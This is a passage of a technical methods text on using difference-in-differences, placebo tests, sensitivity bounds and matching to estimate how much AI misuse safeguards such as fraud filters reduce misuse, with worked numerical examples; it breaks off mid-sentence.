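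None of these permutation tests works for theta, because relabelling a treated region as a control would put its later misuse, including any effect of the filter, into $c(y)$. The evaluator has to re-estimate theta leaving out one region at a time instead. Suppose theta is −4 with an account-level standard error of 1.5, giving a p-value of 0.008. Leaving out the treated regions gives −3.8 and −4.2, and leaving out the controls gives −3.6, −4.5 and +0.5. The jackknife standard error is then about 4.1, and the apparent rejection depends on one control region. I would then report the five estimates instead of a p-value.

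The evaluator can also check how much the result depends on the treated region being about as noisy as the controls. Alvarez and colleagues describe a method by Andreas Hagemann for a single treated region with many people in it. The evaluator sets a limit on how much noisier that region's average could be than the least noisy control's, and the method gives a valid test under that limit. The evaluator then raises the limit until the result stops being significant. A result that is significant only when the treated region is assumed to be no noisier than the controls is weak evidence.

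Analysts can instead assume that no region-wide event occurred and use account-level standard errors, but they can then test only whether the filter's estimated effect could be due to chance differences between accounts. Where the law allows it, it is better to give the safeguard to only some accounts within each region, because a local election or jailbreak craze then affects accounts both with and without the safeguard.

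### Misuse that moves elsewhere

A safeguard in one region can push misuse into another. A blocked user can use a VPN to appear to be in a different country, or open an account there. In *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods*, Huber (2026) explains that DiD then estimates the total effect on the treated minus the spillover on the controls.

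In the first fraud example, misuse rose by 6 points in the regions without the classifier. Suppose 2 of those points came from displaced fraudsters. The underlying trend was then +4, so misuse in the treated regions would have reached 54 without the classifier. It reached 44, so the classifier lowered misuse there by 10 points. DiD gives −12, which overstates the reduction by the 2 points of displacement.

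If all forty regions have the same amount of traffic, the fifteen treated regions avoided 15 × 10 = 150 units of misuse and the other twenty-five gained 25 × 2 = 50, so a third of the misuse that the classifier kept out of the treated regions moved to the others. With 250 control regions, the same displacement would have added only 0.2 to each, and DiD would have been nearly right about the treated regions. But the company would have been less likely to notice that a third of the misuse had still moved.

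Spillovers can also lower misuse among the controls, which makes DiD understate the benefit. For example, a fraud ring that loses its main market may shut down everywhere. In US patent data from after the First World War, Huber finds that compulsory licensing of enemy-owned patents increased patenting both in the licensed fields and in closely related ones, so comparing the two understates the total effect.

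Theta is a poor detector of displacement. If displaced misuse spreads evenly over the control accounts, every control's change rises by the same amount and theta stays the same. If it's concentrated in some accounts, theta can move in the wrong direction. In the original developer example, theta was −4. If blocked customers buy access from resellers whose accounts already had high misuse, and this adds 10 flags to each high-misuse control, the average change for all controls rises by 2 and the average for matched controls by 6, so theta becomes zero. The test then passes even though displacement has added a further error of 2 flags to the DiD estimate.

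Staggered rollouts can repeat the error. Some of the users whose misuse the filter drives out of wave 1 will move to wave 2, where they raise the March baseline. When wave 2 gets the filter in April, those users move on to wave 3. The filter's estimated effect on wave 2 then includes the removal of misuse that was there only because the filter had displaced it from wave 1.

The evaluator can limit the damage by fixing each account's region before the rollout, using its billing country or its usual location in February. Someone who later connects through a VPN then still counts as treated, and any misuse they continue counts against the safeguard. New accounts need a separate check, such as whether sign-ups in the control regions jumped after the launch. The evaluator can also compare controls that displaced users could easily reach, because they share a language or payment system with the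 treated regions, with controls that they probably couldn't. If misuse rose only in the controls that were easy to reach, displacement is a likely reason. Huber turns this idea into a formal test of whether supposedly unexposed units show no spillover, but the test needs more than one pre-period. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) instead uses controls that never adopt and have the same exposure to other units' treatment.

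### Users who act before the launch

Companies usually announce safeguards in advance, and some users will react. Suppose the developers due to get the filter in March hear about it in early February, and those planning fraud hurry to finish. This raises the treated accounts' February average by 5 flags, from 34 to 39, and doesn't affect April. The DiD estimate changes from −11 to −16 because the rush makes the later fall look bigger. The baseline gap grows from 16 to 21, so theta changes from −4 to −5.25. Fraudsters who leave as soon as the announcement appears would have the opposite effect.

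The solution is to use January, the last period before the announcement, as the baseline. That lengthens the gap between the two measurements, which makes regression to the mean stronger. A company that plans to measure only one pre-period should therefore finish measuring it before telling anyone about the safeguard.

With several waves, everyone else can learn from the first launch that the safeguard is coming. Karim and colleagues point out that not-yet-treated units are valid controls only if they don't react early either. If fraudsters in waves 2 and 3 see what happened in wave 1 and rush to act before the filter reaches them, misuse among wave 1's controls rises in March and the filter looks more effective than it is. Units that will never get the safeguard would be safer controls, but few rollouts leave any. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*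 (2026) handles early reactions and diverging trends together, and its method can analyze each wave separately when there are never-treated controls.

### Rollouts by product

Some companies stage a safeguard by product instead, for example in a chatbot's phone app first and in its programming interface later. This has an advantage over a rollout by region, because a law or an election in one country affects users of both products there, and DiD removes its effect if the two products respond equally.

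Displacement is much worse between products, however, because a person can switch within seconds and without a VPN. Suppose a user makes ten fraud attempts a month in the app and none through the programming interface. After the app gets the filter, they make four in the app and five through the programming interface. Attempts fell by six in the app and rose by five in the programming interface, so DiD between products gives −11, although the user's total fell by only one, from ten to nine.

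The company can avoid this by linking accounts and counting each person's attempts across all products. People who used only the app in February then form the treated group, and people who used only the programming interface form the control group. People who used both belong in neither group, but the evaluator should still report their outcomes because they can switch products most easily. In the example above, the treated person's change is −1. The control group's change could still include displacement if some users share accounts or buy access from others.

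Matching across products is also harder to defend than matching across regions. Fifty flags per 1,000 requests may come from persistent fraud in a consumer app but from a badly configured automated tool in the API. Accounts with the same past flag rate would then have quite different future rates, so unconfoundedness would fail and theta would probably differ from zero whether or not the trends are parallel. And a company with forty regions may have only two or three products, so if a new model or price change reaches one product in March, its effect can't be separated from the safeguard's, just as the effect of an election can't be when it happens in the only treated country.

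When a company can choose whether to stagger a rollout by region or by product, regions are usually better for misuse that depends on language, local payment systems or local victims, because that misuse can't easily move to another region. Products are better when national events are the main worry and the company can reliably link a person's accounts.

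## What a few earlier periods can add

If a company has two to eight pre-periods instead of one, an evaluator can run a placebo test as well as the matched-control test. But a placebo test on such a short history often misses a difference in trends, so passing it is weak evidence that the trends are parallel.

### How often a placebo test finds a drift

Suppose a company measures misuse in January and February, turns on a filter on 1 March and measures again in March. Without the filter, misuse would rise by 1 more flag a month in the treated group than in the untreated group, as it did from January to February, so the DiD estimate is off by 1 flag. If the placebo estimate has a standard error of 1, a test at the 5% level detects this difference in trends only 17% of the time.

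With a drift of 2, the placebo test rejects about half the time. But if the DiD estimate has the same standard error, its 95% confidence interval also excludes the true effect about half the time, because the drift shifts both estimates by the same amount. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, points out that this is ten times the intended rate of 5%.

How much a longer history helps depends on the noise. The table shows the chance of detecting a steady drift of 1 per month when each month-to-month comparison has a standard error of 1.

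| Pre-periods | Each month's noise is independent | Each month's shock persists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 52% | 29% |
| 4 | 89% | 41% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 75% |

Misuse probably lies between the two columns. Both assume steady drift, which is the kind a longer history detects most easily. Roth notes that extra periods may not help if only recent events determine who gets treated. In a study of COVID-19 cases, for example, trends before 2019 would reveal very little.

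Having many units also helps if they are independent. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) finds that a pre-trend test detects a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 63% of runs.

Published studies often have too little power to reliably detect a drift that would seriously bias their results. Roth found 70 papers in three economics journals that plotted group differences before and after treatment, and could analyse 12 of them. For each paper, Roth calculated how steep a steady drift had to be for a test on the pre-periods to detect it 80% of the time. The bias from such a drift was often about as large as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. With a drift that the test would detect half the time, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time in the worst case. None of the 12 papers discussed how large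 a drift its data could rule out.

### Keeping only the rollouts that pass

Using the placebo test to decide which estimates to report can make the bias worse. In the example with a drift of 1, the placebo and DiD estimates both use the February figures. If the gap between the groups looks too small in February by chance, its rise from January also looks too small, and the rollout is more likely to pass the placebo test. The gap's rise from February to March then looks too large, which adds to the error in the DiD estimate. With independent noise each month, the DiD estimate is off by an average of 1.15 among rollouts that pass, compared with 1 across all rollouts.

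The increase was larger in some of the papers that Roth examined. With a drift that the test would detect half the time, passing the test roughly doubled the bias for the first period after treatment in the worst case. For the average effect over all later periods, passing increased the bias by up to 48%.

If parallel trends hold throughout, keeping only the estimates that pass the test adds no bias, because the test is equally likely to discard estimates that are too high and too low. The confidence intervals are then, if anything, too wide. But the evaluator doesn't know whether the trends are parallel.

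If a company evaluates many safeguards, half with no drift and half with a drift of 1, the average error in its DiD estimates is 0.5. If it keeps only the rollouts that pass a placebo test with two pre-periods, 47% of those still have the drift, and their average error is larger than that of all the drifting rollouts before screening. The screening therefore raises the overall average error slightly, to 0.54. A more powerful test would discard enough of the drifting rollouts to reduce it.

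The test in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) avoids the extra bias if noise is independent and equally large in every period. With two pre-periods, one way to do this is to use the average of January and February as the baseline for the effect. An unusually low February and an unusually high January both lower the placebo estimate, but they move the baseline in opposite directions. Passing the test therefore no longer makes a particular error in the effect estimate more likely. However, the baseline is now earlier, so a drift of 1 per month biases the effect estimate by 1.5 instead of 1.

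### Making the analyst show that the drift is small

An ordinary placebo test assumes that there is no drift unless the data show otherwise, so noisy data make it easier to pass. An equivalence test instead assumes that the drift is too large to neglect unless the data show that it is smaller than a threshold the analyst sets.

Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, suggest that analysts who can't justify a threshold in advance report the smallest one their data would support. Suppose the placebo estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 1. It easily passes an ordinary test, with a p-value of 0.62, but the smallest threshold that an equivalence test supports at the 5% level is about 2.1. A drift of that size would hardly matter if the DiD estimate were −12, but it could explain all of an estimate of −2.

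This standard is hard to meet with a short history. Even if the groups have no drift, an evaluator whose estimate has a standard error of 1 has less than a 10% chance of showing that the drift is below 1. An 80% chance would require a standard error of about 0.34, which takes almost nine times as many independent units.

With three or more pre-periods, the analyst also has to choose how to combine the differences. Dette and Schumann offer tests for the largest difference, the average difference and the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared difference. The average can hide a problem, because differences of +3 and −3 cancel, so Dette and Schumann recommend the average only when all the differences probably have the same sign.

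The threshold must also suit the number of pre-periods. Dette and Schumann measure every difference from the last pre-period, so a steady drift of 1 per period adds up to 7 over eight pre-periods. A threshold of 3 for the largest difference would therefore be strict with eight pre-periods and lenient with two.

### Using earlier changes to bound the error

An evaluator can also accept that the trends may differ and ask by how much. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, assume that the later difference in trends is at most a stated multiple, $\bar M$, of the largest earlier one. For one period after the rollout,

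$$|\text{error of DiD}| \le \bar M \times \text{largest earlier difference in trends}.$$

In one version of the first fraud example, misuse rose by 6 more in the treated regions than in the others between December and February. The DiD estimate was −12, and with $\bar M = 1$ the error is at most 6, so the effect is between −18 and −6. The range first includes zero at $\bar M = 2$, so the conclusion that the classifier reduced misuse holds unless the later difference was at least twice the earlier one.

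These bounds do not account for sampling noise. If both estimates have a standard error of 1 and the noise is independent across periods, the absolute values of their sampling errors add up to at most about 3.4 in 95% of samples. A simple, cautious interval for $\bar M = 1$ is therefore −12 ± (6 + 3.4), or −21.4 to −2.6. Rambachan and Roth provide more refined methods in their R package, `HonestDiD`.

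With two pre-periods, the bound depends on a single earlier change. If the two groups had happened to move together between December and February, that change would be zero, and multiplying it by 2 or 5 would still give zero. The evaluator would then be assuming parallel trends again, except for the allowance for noise.

Rambachan and Roth also consider differences in trends that evolve smoothly. In the fraud example, the earlier difference of 6 would then continue, give or take some amount $M$. If it continues exactly, the effect is −18, and with $M = 2$ the effect lies between −20 and −16. Two pre-periods are enough to estimate the slope of the drift, but the evaluator needs at least three, or outside knowledge, to judge how much the slope tends to change.

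Few published findings survive this kind of analysis. In *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 49 political science studies. A joint test of the pre-periods rejected parallel pre-trends in about a quarter of them, and parallel trends looked highly implausible in at least six. For the 42 studies with enough pre-periods, they corrected each estimate for the departure from parallel trends just before treatment, then let that departure change by up to half the largest earlier change. Only eight studies (19%) still showed a statistically significant effect. Even when they held the departure constant, half of the studies lost significance.

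The other studies' data are too imprecise to distinguish the effect from a mild failure of parallel trends, though Chiu and colleagues stress that this doesn't necessarily make the studies wrong. An evaluator of a new safeguard should expect the same problem and plan for a larger sample than an ordinary DiD estimate needs.

### Extrapolating only if the past looks good enough

Rambachan and Roth's bound applies no matter how much the groups diverged before the rollout. But an evaluator may think a large divergence shows that the comparison is bad, and would then have little reason to trust any bound based on that comparison.

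*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2026) turns this idea into an assumption called conditional extrapolation. If the earlier differences in trends are within an acceptable level that the analyst sets in advance, the later differences are assumed to be no larger than the earlier ones. If the earlier differences exceed that level, the assumption puts no limit on the later ones.

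The analyst first estimates the earlier differences and stops if they reach the acceptable level. Otherwise, the analyst reports the DiD estimate with an interval that allows for both the earlier differences and sampling noise. In the fraud example, the earlier difference was 6, so with an acceptable level of 5 the analyst would stop without reporting an estimate. With a level of 10, the analyst would report the interval calculated above, from −21.4 to −2.6.

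This interval remains valid after a pass, but conventional intervals do not when trends differ. Mikhaeil and Harshaw simulate three pre-periods with 100 units per group in each period. Among samples that pass, conventional intervals contain the true effect too rarely, while theirs contain it at least as often as they should if the true earlier difference is within the acceptable level. The theoretical guarantee requires the true difference to be below the acceptable level by clearly more than sampling noise. For example, with a standard error of 1, an estimate of 6 would be too close to a level of 7.

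The method needs at least two pre-periods, and the evaluator has to choose the acceptable level because the data don't determine it. Mikhaeil and Harshaw illustrate the method with a Vietnamese reform that dissolved some district councils, and set the level at half of the outcome. Under the same rule, the level for the treated regions would be half of their February misuse, or 25 cases per 100,000, which is more than twice the classifier's estimated effect. Someone evaluating a safeguard should choose a level well below the effect they hope to detect.

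### Ranking the latest change among earlier ones

In *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, de Chaisemartin (July 2026) proposed comparing the size of the DiD estimate with the sizes of earlier placebo estimates. If the safeguard did nothing, they should be similar, so an unusually large DiD estimate is evidence of an effect.

This test doesn't need parallel trends. The groups may drift apart steadily or switch direction, as long as the typical size of the differences stays the same. That condition would fail for a new scam that is still growing, because the differences between groups probably grow with it.

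Suppose there are $k$ earlier changes and, when the safeguard has no effect, every ordering of the $k+1$ changes by size is equally likely. This is only approximately true, because neighbouring changes share a period. Under this assumption, the latest change is the largest with probability $1/(k+1)$, which is also the smallest p-value the test can give.

| Pre-periods | Earlier changes | Smallest possible p-value |
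|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.05 |

A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 earlier changes. De Chaisemartin proves that the test works as the history grows without limit, but doesn't discuss this minimum. The paper's rule is to reject if at least 95% of all the changes, counting the latest one, are no larger than the latest. This rule always rejects when the latest change is the largest, so with two earlier changes it would falsely reject a third of the time. With 19, it would also reject when the latest change ranks second, because 19/20 is exactly 95%, so the false rejection rate would be 10%. To avoid this, the evaluator can divide the number of changes at least as large as the latest, including itself, by $k+1$, and use the result as the p-value.

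Ranking also helps to judge $\bar M = 1$, which Rambachan and Roth call a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before treatment as after. For one later period, that bound fails if the latest difference in trends is larger than every earlier one. If all orderings are equally likely, it fails half the time with two pre-periods and an eighth of the time with eight. An evaluator with two pre-periods should therefore also report results for larger values of $\bar M$.

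### A month of daily data is still one month

A company with only February's figures could split them into 28 daily pre-periods, but a test on them would have little power to detect drift. In the earlier example, the drift was 1 flag a month, and comparing two monthly averages estimated it with a standard error of 1. Fitting a straight line to the 28 daily gaps between the groups gives a standard error of about 2.5 for the monthly drift, even if the noise is independent from day to day. The test then detects the drift 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. It does worse than the two-month comparison because it uses half as much data and the drift has had less time to show.

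Daily noise usually isn't independent, since a scam or a school holiday lasts several days. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.9 and fades steadily as days get further apart, 28 days contain about as much information on February's average gap as two independent days. A temporary rise can also look like a trend, so a test that treats the days as independent will reject parallel trends too often. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* finds that correlation over time sharply reduces the power to detect a treatment effect.

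With daily data, the rank test has 27 earlier changes and can reach a p-value of 1/28, or about 0.036, but it compares the change on launch day with ordinary day-to-day changes. A filter that reduces misuse gradually over a month might have almost no effect on its first day. If the launch is on a Monday, the usual change from Sunday to Monday could also look like an effect.

Daily figures are more useful for finding sudden events, such as a rush of fraud after an announcement or a spike in the days before the company chose which accounts to treat. If there was a spike before the selection, the evaluator should expect regression to the mean.

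### What later waves reveal about the first

In a rollout by waves, later waves have more pre-periods. If measurement began in February, the developer accounts that got a misuse filter in March, April and May had one, two and three pre-periods respectively. The evaluator can therefore run a placebo test for wave 2 by comparing its change from February to March with wave 3's.

Suppose wave 2 went from 26 flags to 28 and wave 3 from 18 to 20. Both rose by 2, so the placebo estimate is zero. This supports using wave 3 as the control for wave 2. It also means that either wave, used as the control for wave 1, gives the same estimated effect in the month wave 1 got the filter. If wave 2 had risen by 5 and wave 3 had fallen by 1, that estimate would differ by 6 flags depending on which wave the evaluator used as the control.

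Such a disagreement can contradict some versions of the parallel trends assumption but not others. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (Marcus and Sant'Anna, 2020) explains that different DiD methods for staggered rollouts rely on different versions. If the evaluator assumes that wave 1 would have moved like wave 2 and also like wave 3, then waves 2 and 3 must have moved alike, and the data can contradict that. The disagreement does not contradict the weaker assumption that wave 1 would have moved like the average of waves 2 and 3.

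Neither comparison shows how wave 1 would have moved without the filter. The company may have put the worst accounts in wave 1 and sorted the rest by language. Waves 2 and 3 could then have moved exactly in parallel while misuse in wave 1 was about to fall back from a spike. The filter in wave 1 may also have pushed some misuse into waves 2 and 3 in March, which would distort the placebo test.

Plots that combine the waves can hide this gap. They usually show the average placebo estimate for each period before the rollout. In this example, wave 1 has no placebo estimate and wave 3 has no controls, so all the placebo estimates come from wave 2. But half of the accounts used to estimate the effect are in wave 1. Averages can also hide drifts in opposite directions when several waves have earlier periods. The evaluator should show each wave separately and say which ones have no placebo test.

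### Running both tests

A second pre-period can help explain a negative theta. In the original example with developer accounts, the baseline gap was 16 flags and theta was −4. DiD was right if the company had chosen accounts by their lasting level of misuse, but wrong by 4 flags if it had chosen them by their February flags.

If the gap came from lasting differences, it would also have been 16 in December. If accounts were selected on February's flags, many of them would have been having an unusually bad month, so the December gap would have been only 12, assuming as before that temporary shocks are gone after two months. The placebo estimate would be zero in the first case and +4 in the second.

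But a placebo estimate of +4 could also mean that misuse in the treated accounts was rising steadily. October figures would separate that case from a February spike:

| Gap between treated and untreated accounts | October | December | February | April, no filter | Placebo estimate, December to February | Error of DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by lasting misuse | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
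| Chosen by February flags | 12 | 12 | 16 | 12 | +4 | −4 |
| Misuse rising steadily | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | +4 | +4 |

Theta could be −4 in all three rows, because it uses no April figures from the treated accounts. The placebo estimate from December to February can't distinguish the last two rows, even though their DiD errors have opposite signs. An evaluator who treated a fading spike as a steady trend would correct the estimate in the wrong direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a placebo estimate of 4, the evaluator also needs its standard error to be no more than about 1.4.

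The matched-control test can detect some changes that begin only after the rollout. Suppose the gap stayed at 16 all winter, but in March a new scam spread fastest among accounts that already had high misuse, raising flags by 2 in untreated low-misuse accounts and by 10 in untreated high-misuse ones. The placebo test passes because it uses only data from before March. But theta is 6.8 − 3.6 = +3.2, which suggests that misuse in the treated accounts would have risen faster than in the untreated group as a whole.

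Placebo tests work better when there is no baseline gap. If the groups had equal misuse in February but had been 5 flags apart in December, the placebo estimate shows that they were converging or crossing, while theta is close to zero whatever their trends. Neither test can detect an event that affects only the treated group after the rollout.

Testing lagged-outcome adjustment on the old data, by matching accounts on December's flags and comparing them in February, can make a sound method look bad. If the company chose accounts by their February flags, treated accounts will have higher February misuse than untreated accounts with the same December figure. Matching on February's flags could still give the right answer for April. The check is fair only if the company had fixed the rollout order by December.

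If either rejection would change the analysis, the evaluator should run each test at the 2.5% level, as with two waves. Reporting both estimates with their intervals is also better than dropping DiD whenever one test rejects. Theta and the DiD estimate both use the untreated accounts' figures, so keeping only the rollouts with a small theta can distort the remaining estimates, as keeping only those that pass a placebo test does.

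## What to report when the test rejects or cannot decide

When the matched-control test rejects, the DiD estimate and the lagged-outcome estimate can't both be right, but theta alone can't show which is wrong. When the test passes with a wide interval for theta, the estimates may still differ by an amount that matters. In both cases, the evaluator should first report the two estimates side by side, because they often limit how large the effect can be.

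### The two estimates as a range

In the original example with developer accounts, the misuse filter changed misuse by −11 flags according to DiD and by −7 according to lagged-outcome adjustment. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in a 2009 textbook that, in linear models, such a pair brackets the true effect if one of the two assumptions holds. Ding and Li proved that the same order holds without a linear model, under two conditions:

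- Among untreated units, one more flag in February goes with less than one more flag in April, at every level of misuse.
- The whole distribution of past misuse is higher in one group. If it is higher among the treated, then at every level, the share of treated units at or below that level is no larger than the share of untreated units.

The evaluator can check both conditions because they involve only observed figures. Both hold in the example: untreated accounts that started 40 flags higher ended 30 flags higher, and 40% of treated accounts started at the low level, compared with 80% of untreated ones.

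The order of the estimates then depends on which group started with more misuse:

| Treated units start with | Order of the estimates | If the safeguard reduces misuse |
|---|---|---|
| More misuse | DiD is lower | DiD gives the larger reduction |
| Less misuse | DiD is higher | Lagged-outcome adjustment gives the larger reduction |

Economists usually explain the result with job training, where participants start with low earnings and the training is meant to raise them. DiD then gives the more optimistic estimate. It also does so when a safeguard goes first where misuse is high, because both the starting gap and the intended effect are reversed. When a safeguard goes first where misuse is low, only the intended effect is reversed, so DiD gives the less optimistic estimate.

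Ding and Li's road data illustrate that last case. The roads that got rumble strips were slightly safer to begin with. In 2008, 29.9% of them had at least one crash, compared with 33.4% of the control roads. In 2012, 27.2% of the treated roads had a crash. The estimated figure without the strips is 29.4% with DiD and 32.4% with lagged-outcome adjustment, so the estimated reductions are 2.2 and 5.2 percentage points, respectively.

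The first condition always holds for a yes-or-no outcome like this one. It can fail for counts when misuse grows in proportion to its level, because the gap between heavy misusers and the rest then widens. If it fails, the order of the estimates may reverse.

### When the effect lies outside the range

A reader who accepts that either parallel trends or unconfoundedness holds, without knowing which, can combine the two confidence intervals. Suppose each group has 1,000 accounts and a standard deviation of 20 in the change in flags. The standard errors are then about 0.9 for DiD and 1.1 for lagged-outcome adjustment. The combined interval runs from −12.8, the lower limit for DiD, to −4.9, the upper limit for lagged-outcome adjustment.

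The effect can also fall strictly between the two estimates. This can happen in the earlier model, where each account has a lasting level of misuse plus passing shocks that are gone by April. In that model, DiD exaggerates the reduction by the part of the 16-flag baseline gap that came from passing shocks.

| How the company chose accounts | Part of the gap that was passing | True effect |
|---|---|---|
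| By their lasting level | 0 | −11 |
| By both their lasting level and February flags | 2 | −9 |
| By February flags alone | 4 | −7 |
| By how far February flags exceeded the account's usual level | 10 | −1 |

In the last row neither assumption holds, and the effect is well outside the range. An alert that fires when an account's flags jump would select accounts in this way. The effect can also lie outside the range if a new scam reaches only the treated accounts. Ding and Li stress that when both assumptions fail, the data don't show whether the effect is inside the range or, if it is outside, on which side. Before presenting −11 and −7 as limits, the evaluator should therefore ask how the company chose the accounts.

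### A middle estimate

A company with December figures can calculate a third estimate by matching treated and untreated accounts on their December misuse, then comparing their changes from February to April. Park and Sasaki recommend this hybrid of matching and DiD when a researcher has to choose one headline figure.

Their argument uses regret, which is how much worse the reported estimate is than the one the researcher would have reported knowing which assumption was true. Suppose matching on December misuse gives −4, the hybrid gives −9 and DiD gives −11. Reporting −11 is off by 7 flags if the matching assumption is true, and reporting −4 is off by 7 if parallel trends is true. The hybrid is off by at most 5 in either case, so it has the smallest worst-case regret of the three. This holds for any loss that depends only on the distance from the truth and never falls as that distance grows.

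The hybrid has to be the middle estimate for this to work. Park and Sasaki guarantee that with two conditions, negative selection and stable dynamics. Negative selection means that treated units have lower outcomes beforehand, as people who enter job training do. A company that starts with its worst offenders selects in the opposite direction, so the condition has to be reversed:

- Treated accounts have a higher distribution of December misuse.
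- Among accounts with equal December misuse, treated accounts have at least as much misuse in February, on average.

The stability condition stays the same. Among untreated accounts, misuse must not rise more from February to April in those that had more misuse in December. With these changes, DiD gives the lowest of the three estimates instead of the highest, and the hybrid stays in the middle.

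Park and Sasaki simulate the choice using job-training data, with earnings measured in thousands of dollars. With one comparison group, the worst-case regret in squared error is 2.10 for DiD, 0.07 for matching and 0.04 for the hybrid. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding DiD, but the people in these data differ far more at baseline than accounts in a typical rollout might.

Matching on December misuse before running DiD can create bias if the company chose accounts by their lasting level of misuse. This hybrid limits the error from a wrong assumption, but it is no more likely than the others to be exactly right. An evaluator should report all three estimates. Park and Sasaki mention a since-retracted study of dividend taxes. Its critics found that the effect became statistically insignificant when they replaced the hybrid with ordinary DiD.

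With only one pre-period, the hybrid has to match on February misuse, which makes it identical to lagged-outcome adjustment. That leaves two estimates, −7 and −11 flags. Minimax regret can't choose between them, because the maximum regret is 4 flags either way. If someone insists on a single figure, the evaluator could report the midpoint, −9, which is within 2 flags of both, but should label it as a compromise. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overstating the benefit should quote −7.

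### What matching costs

Matching also affects precision. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences* (Ge and Ham, 2026) compares ordinary DiD with DiD after matching on covariates and after matching on both covariates and past outcomes. In the paper's model, lasting traits determine who gets treated, and their influence on the outcome may change over time.

One-to-one matching on covariates discards most of the controls when there are many. With 200 treated accounts and 2,000 untreated ones, it uses only 200 of the untreated accounts. If parallel trends already hold, this raises the standard error by about 35% with no benefit. If a covariate's influence on misuse is changing, matching on it removes that source of noise and may be worth the lost precision. Weighting keeps every control but loses precision in a similar way. In the developer example, the weights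 of 0.5 and 3 make the 1,000 untreated accounts about as informative as 500 equally weighted ones.

In Ge and Ham's model, an evaluator who has matched on covariates always lowers the variance of the estimate by also matching on February misuse. The matched accounts have the same February figure, so the estimate no longer subtracts one noisy difference from another. But the effect on bias depends on reliability, the share of the variation in February misuse that reflects lasting traits. In the developer example reliability is 0.75, so matching removes three quarters of the lasting gap of 16 flags and leaves 4. Those 4 flags are the error in the lagged-outcome estimate when the company chose accounts by their lasting level.

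If lasting differences stayed the same, DiD would have no error in that case. If they grow by a fraction $g$, DiD is off by $16g$ and the matched estimate by $4(1+g)$, so matching is less biased when $g$ exceeds one third. An evaluator who expects a new scam to double the gap between heavy and light misusers should prefer the matched estimate even if the company ignored February's figures.

With 1,000 accounts in each group, a possible bias of 4 flags matters far more than a standard error of about 1. If only 40 accounts were treated, the standard error would exceed 3 flags, and precision would matter nearly as much as bias. Ge and Ham suggest comparing the estimators by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias.

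### Whole groups that already look alike

An evaluator can look for untreated groups with no baseline gap instead of adjusting for the gap. Callaway and colleagues call these close comparison groups. Suppose a company turns on its filter throughout one country, where accounts average 34 flags in February and 25 in April. The evaluator compares the distribution of February misuse among that country's accounts with the distributions in six untreated countries and keeps the two countries that nearly match it. If accounts in those two countries average 32 and 33 flags in April, the estimated effects are −7 and −8 flags per account.

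Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than when matching individual accounts, unless a whole country had a spike.

Two close groups also provide a check after the rollout. Under DiD, lagged-outcome adjustment and changes-in-changes, the two countries should have the same average in April. If their averages had been 27 and 38, none of the three methods' assumptions could hold for both comparisons.

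The groups need to have the same distribution, since equal averages are enough only for DiD. Even groups with equal distributions can have different trends. One country may have had 34 flags for years, while another had 28 in December and is still rising. They look the same in February, but their April figures will differ even if neither has a filter. With a second pre-period, the evaluator can require the averages to match in both periods, which also protects the estimate if each country has its own steady trend.

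Often no close group exists, particularly when the company started with its worst regions. Callaway and colleagues' method then gives no estimate, although DiD still would. They consider this an advantage, because the evaluator then knows that any answer has to rely on an adjustment for large differences. But the company may still have to decide whether to keep its filter.

### Checks that need no history

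Another check uses an outcome the safeguard can't affect. Suppose the filter blocks fraud but ignores malware requests, which the company also measures. DiD for malware should be close to zero. If malware flags fell by 2 more in the treated accounts than in the others, something besides the filter was probably lowering misuse there, such as the end of a bad month.

Few outcomes are completely unaffected. For example, the filter might lead to bans that also remove some malware requests. Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, let the analyst state ranges for this side effect and for the ratio of the bias in the main outcome to the bias in the other outcome. Suppose the filter itself accounts for between 0 and 1 of the 2 flags, and the bias for fraud is between half and twice the bias for malware. The bias in the DiD estimate for fraud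 is then between −0.5 and −4, so the effect is between −10.5 and −7.

The ranges have to come from knowledge of the product, and wide ranges may leave little to report. A zero for malware is weak evidence if the main worry is a scam that affects only fraud. If fraudsters who meet the filter switch to malware, the malware figure will rise because of the filter.

**How much the gap would have to shrink.** February misuse is itself an outcome that the filter can't affect. Rohde and Hazlett show that DiD is the special case in which the bias is the same in both periods. If the gap without the filter would have been $m$ times as large in April as in February, then

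$$\text{effect} = \text{April gap} - m \times \text{February gap}.$$

The treated accounts ended at 25 flags and the untreated ones at 20, so the effect is $5 - 16m$. Setting $m = 1$ gives the DiD estimate of −11, and $m = 0.75$ gives the lagged-outcome estimate of −7. The effect is zero at $m = 0.31$. Someone who thinks the filter did nothing therefore has to believe that the gap would have shrunk by 69% in two months without it. This figure can be calculated from the four group averages alone, and readers can judge it without knowing statistics. It does not account for sampling noise, which the evaluator should report alongside it.

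The evaluator can also group untreated accounts by why they waited, such as a missing translation or a legal review, and calculate DiD separately against each group. If misuse rose by 2 flags in one group and 5 in the other, the estimates are −11 and −14, and at least one group is a poor control. Similar estimates are more convincing when the groups have little in common, because a scam that affects both groups could distort both estimates. A group whose baseline misuse is closer to that of the treated accounts is especially useful, because the choice between DiD and lagged-outcome adjustment then matters less.

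**How strong a missing cause would have to be.** Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation*, suppose that parallel trends would hold if the analyst could also adjust for some unrecorded trait. Their limit on the bias is

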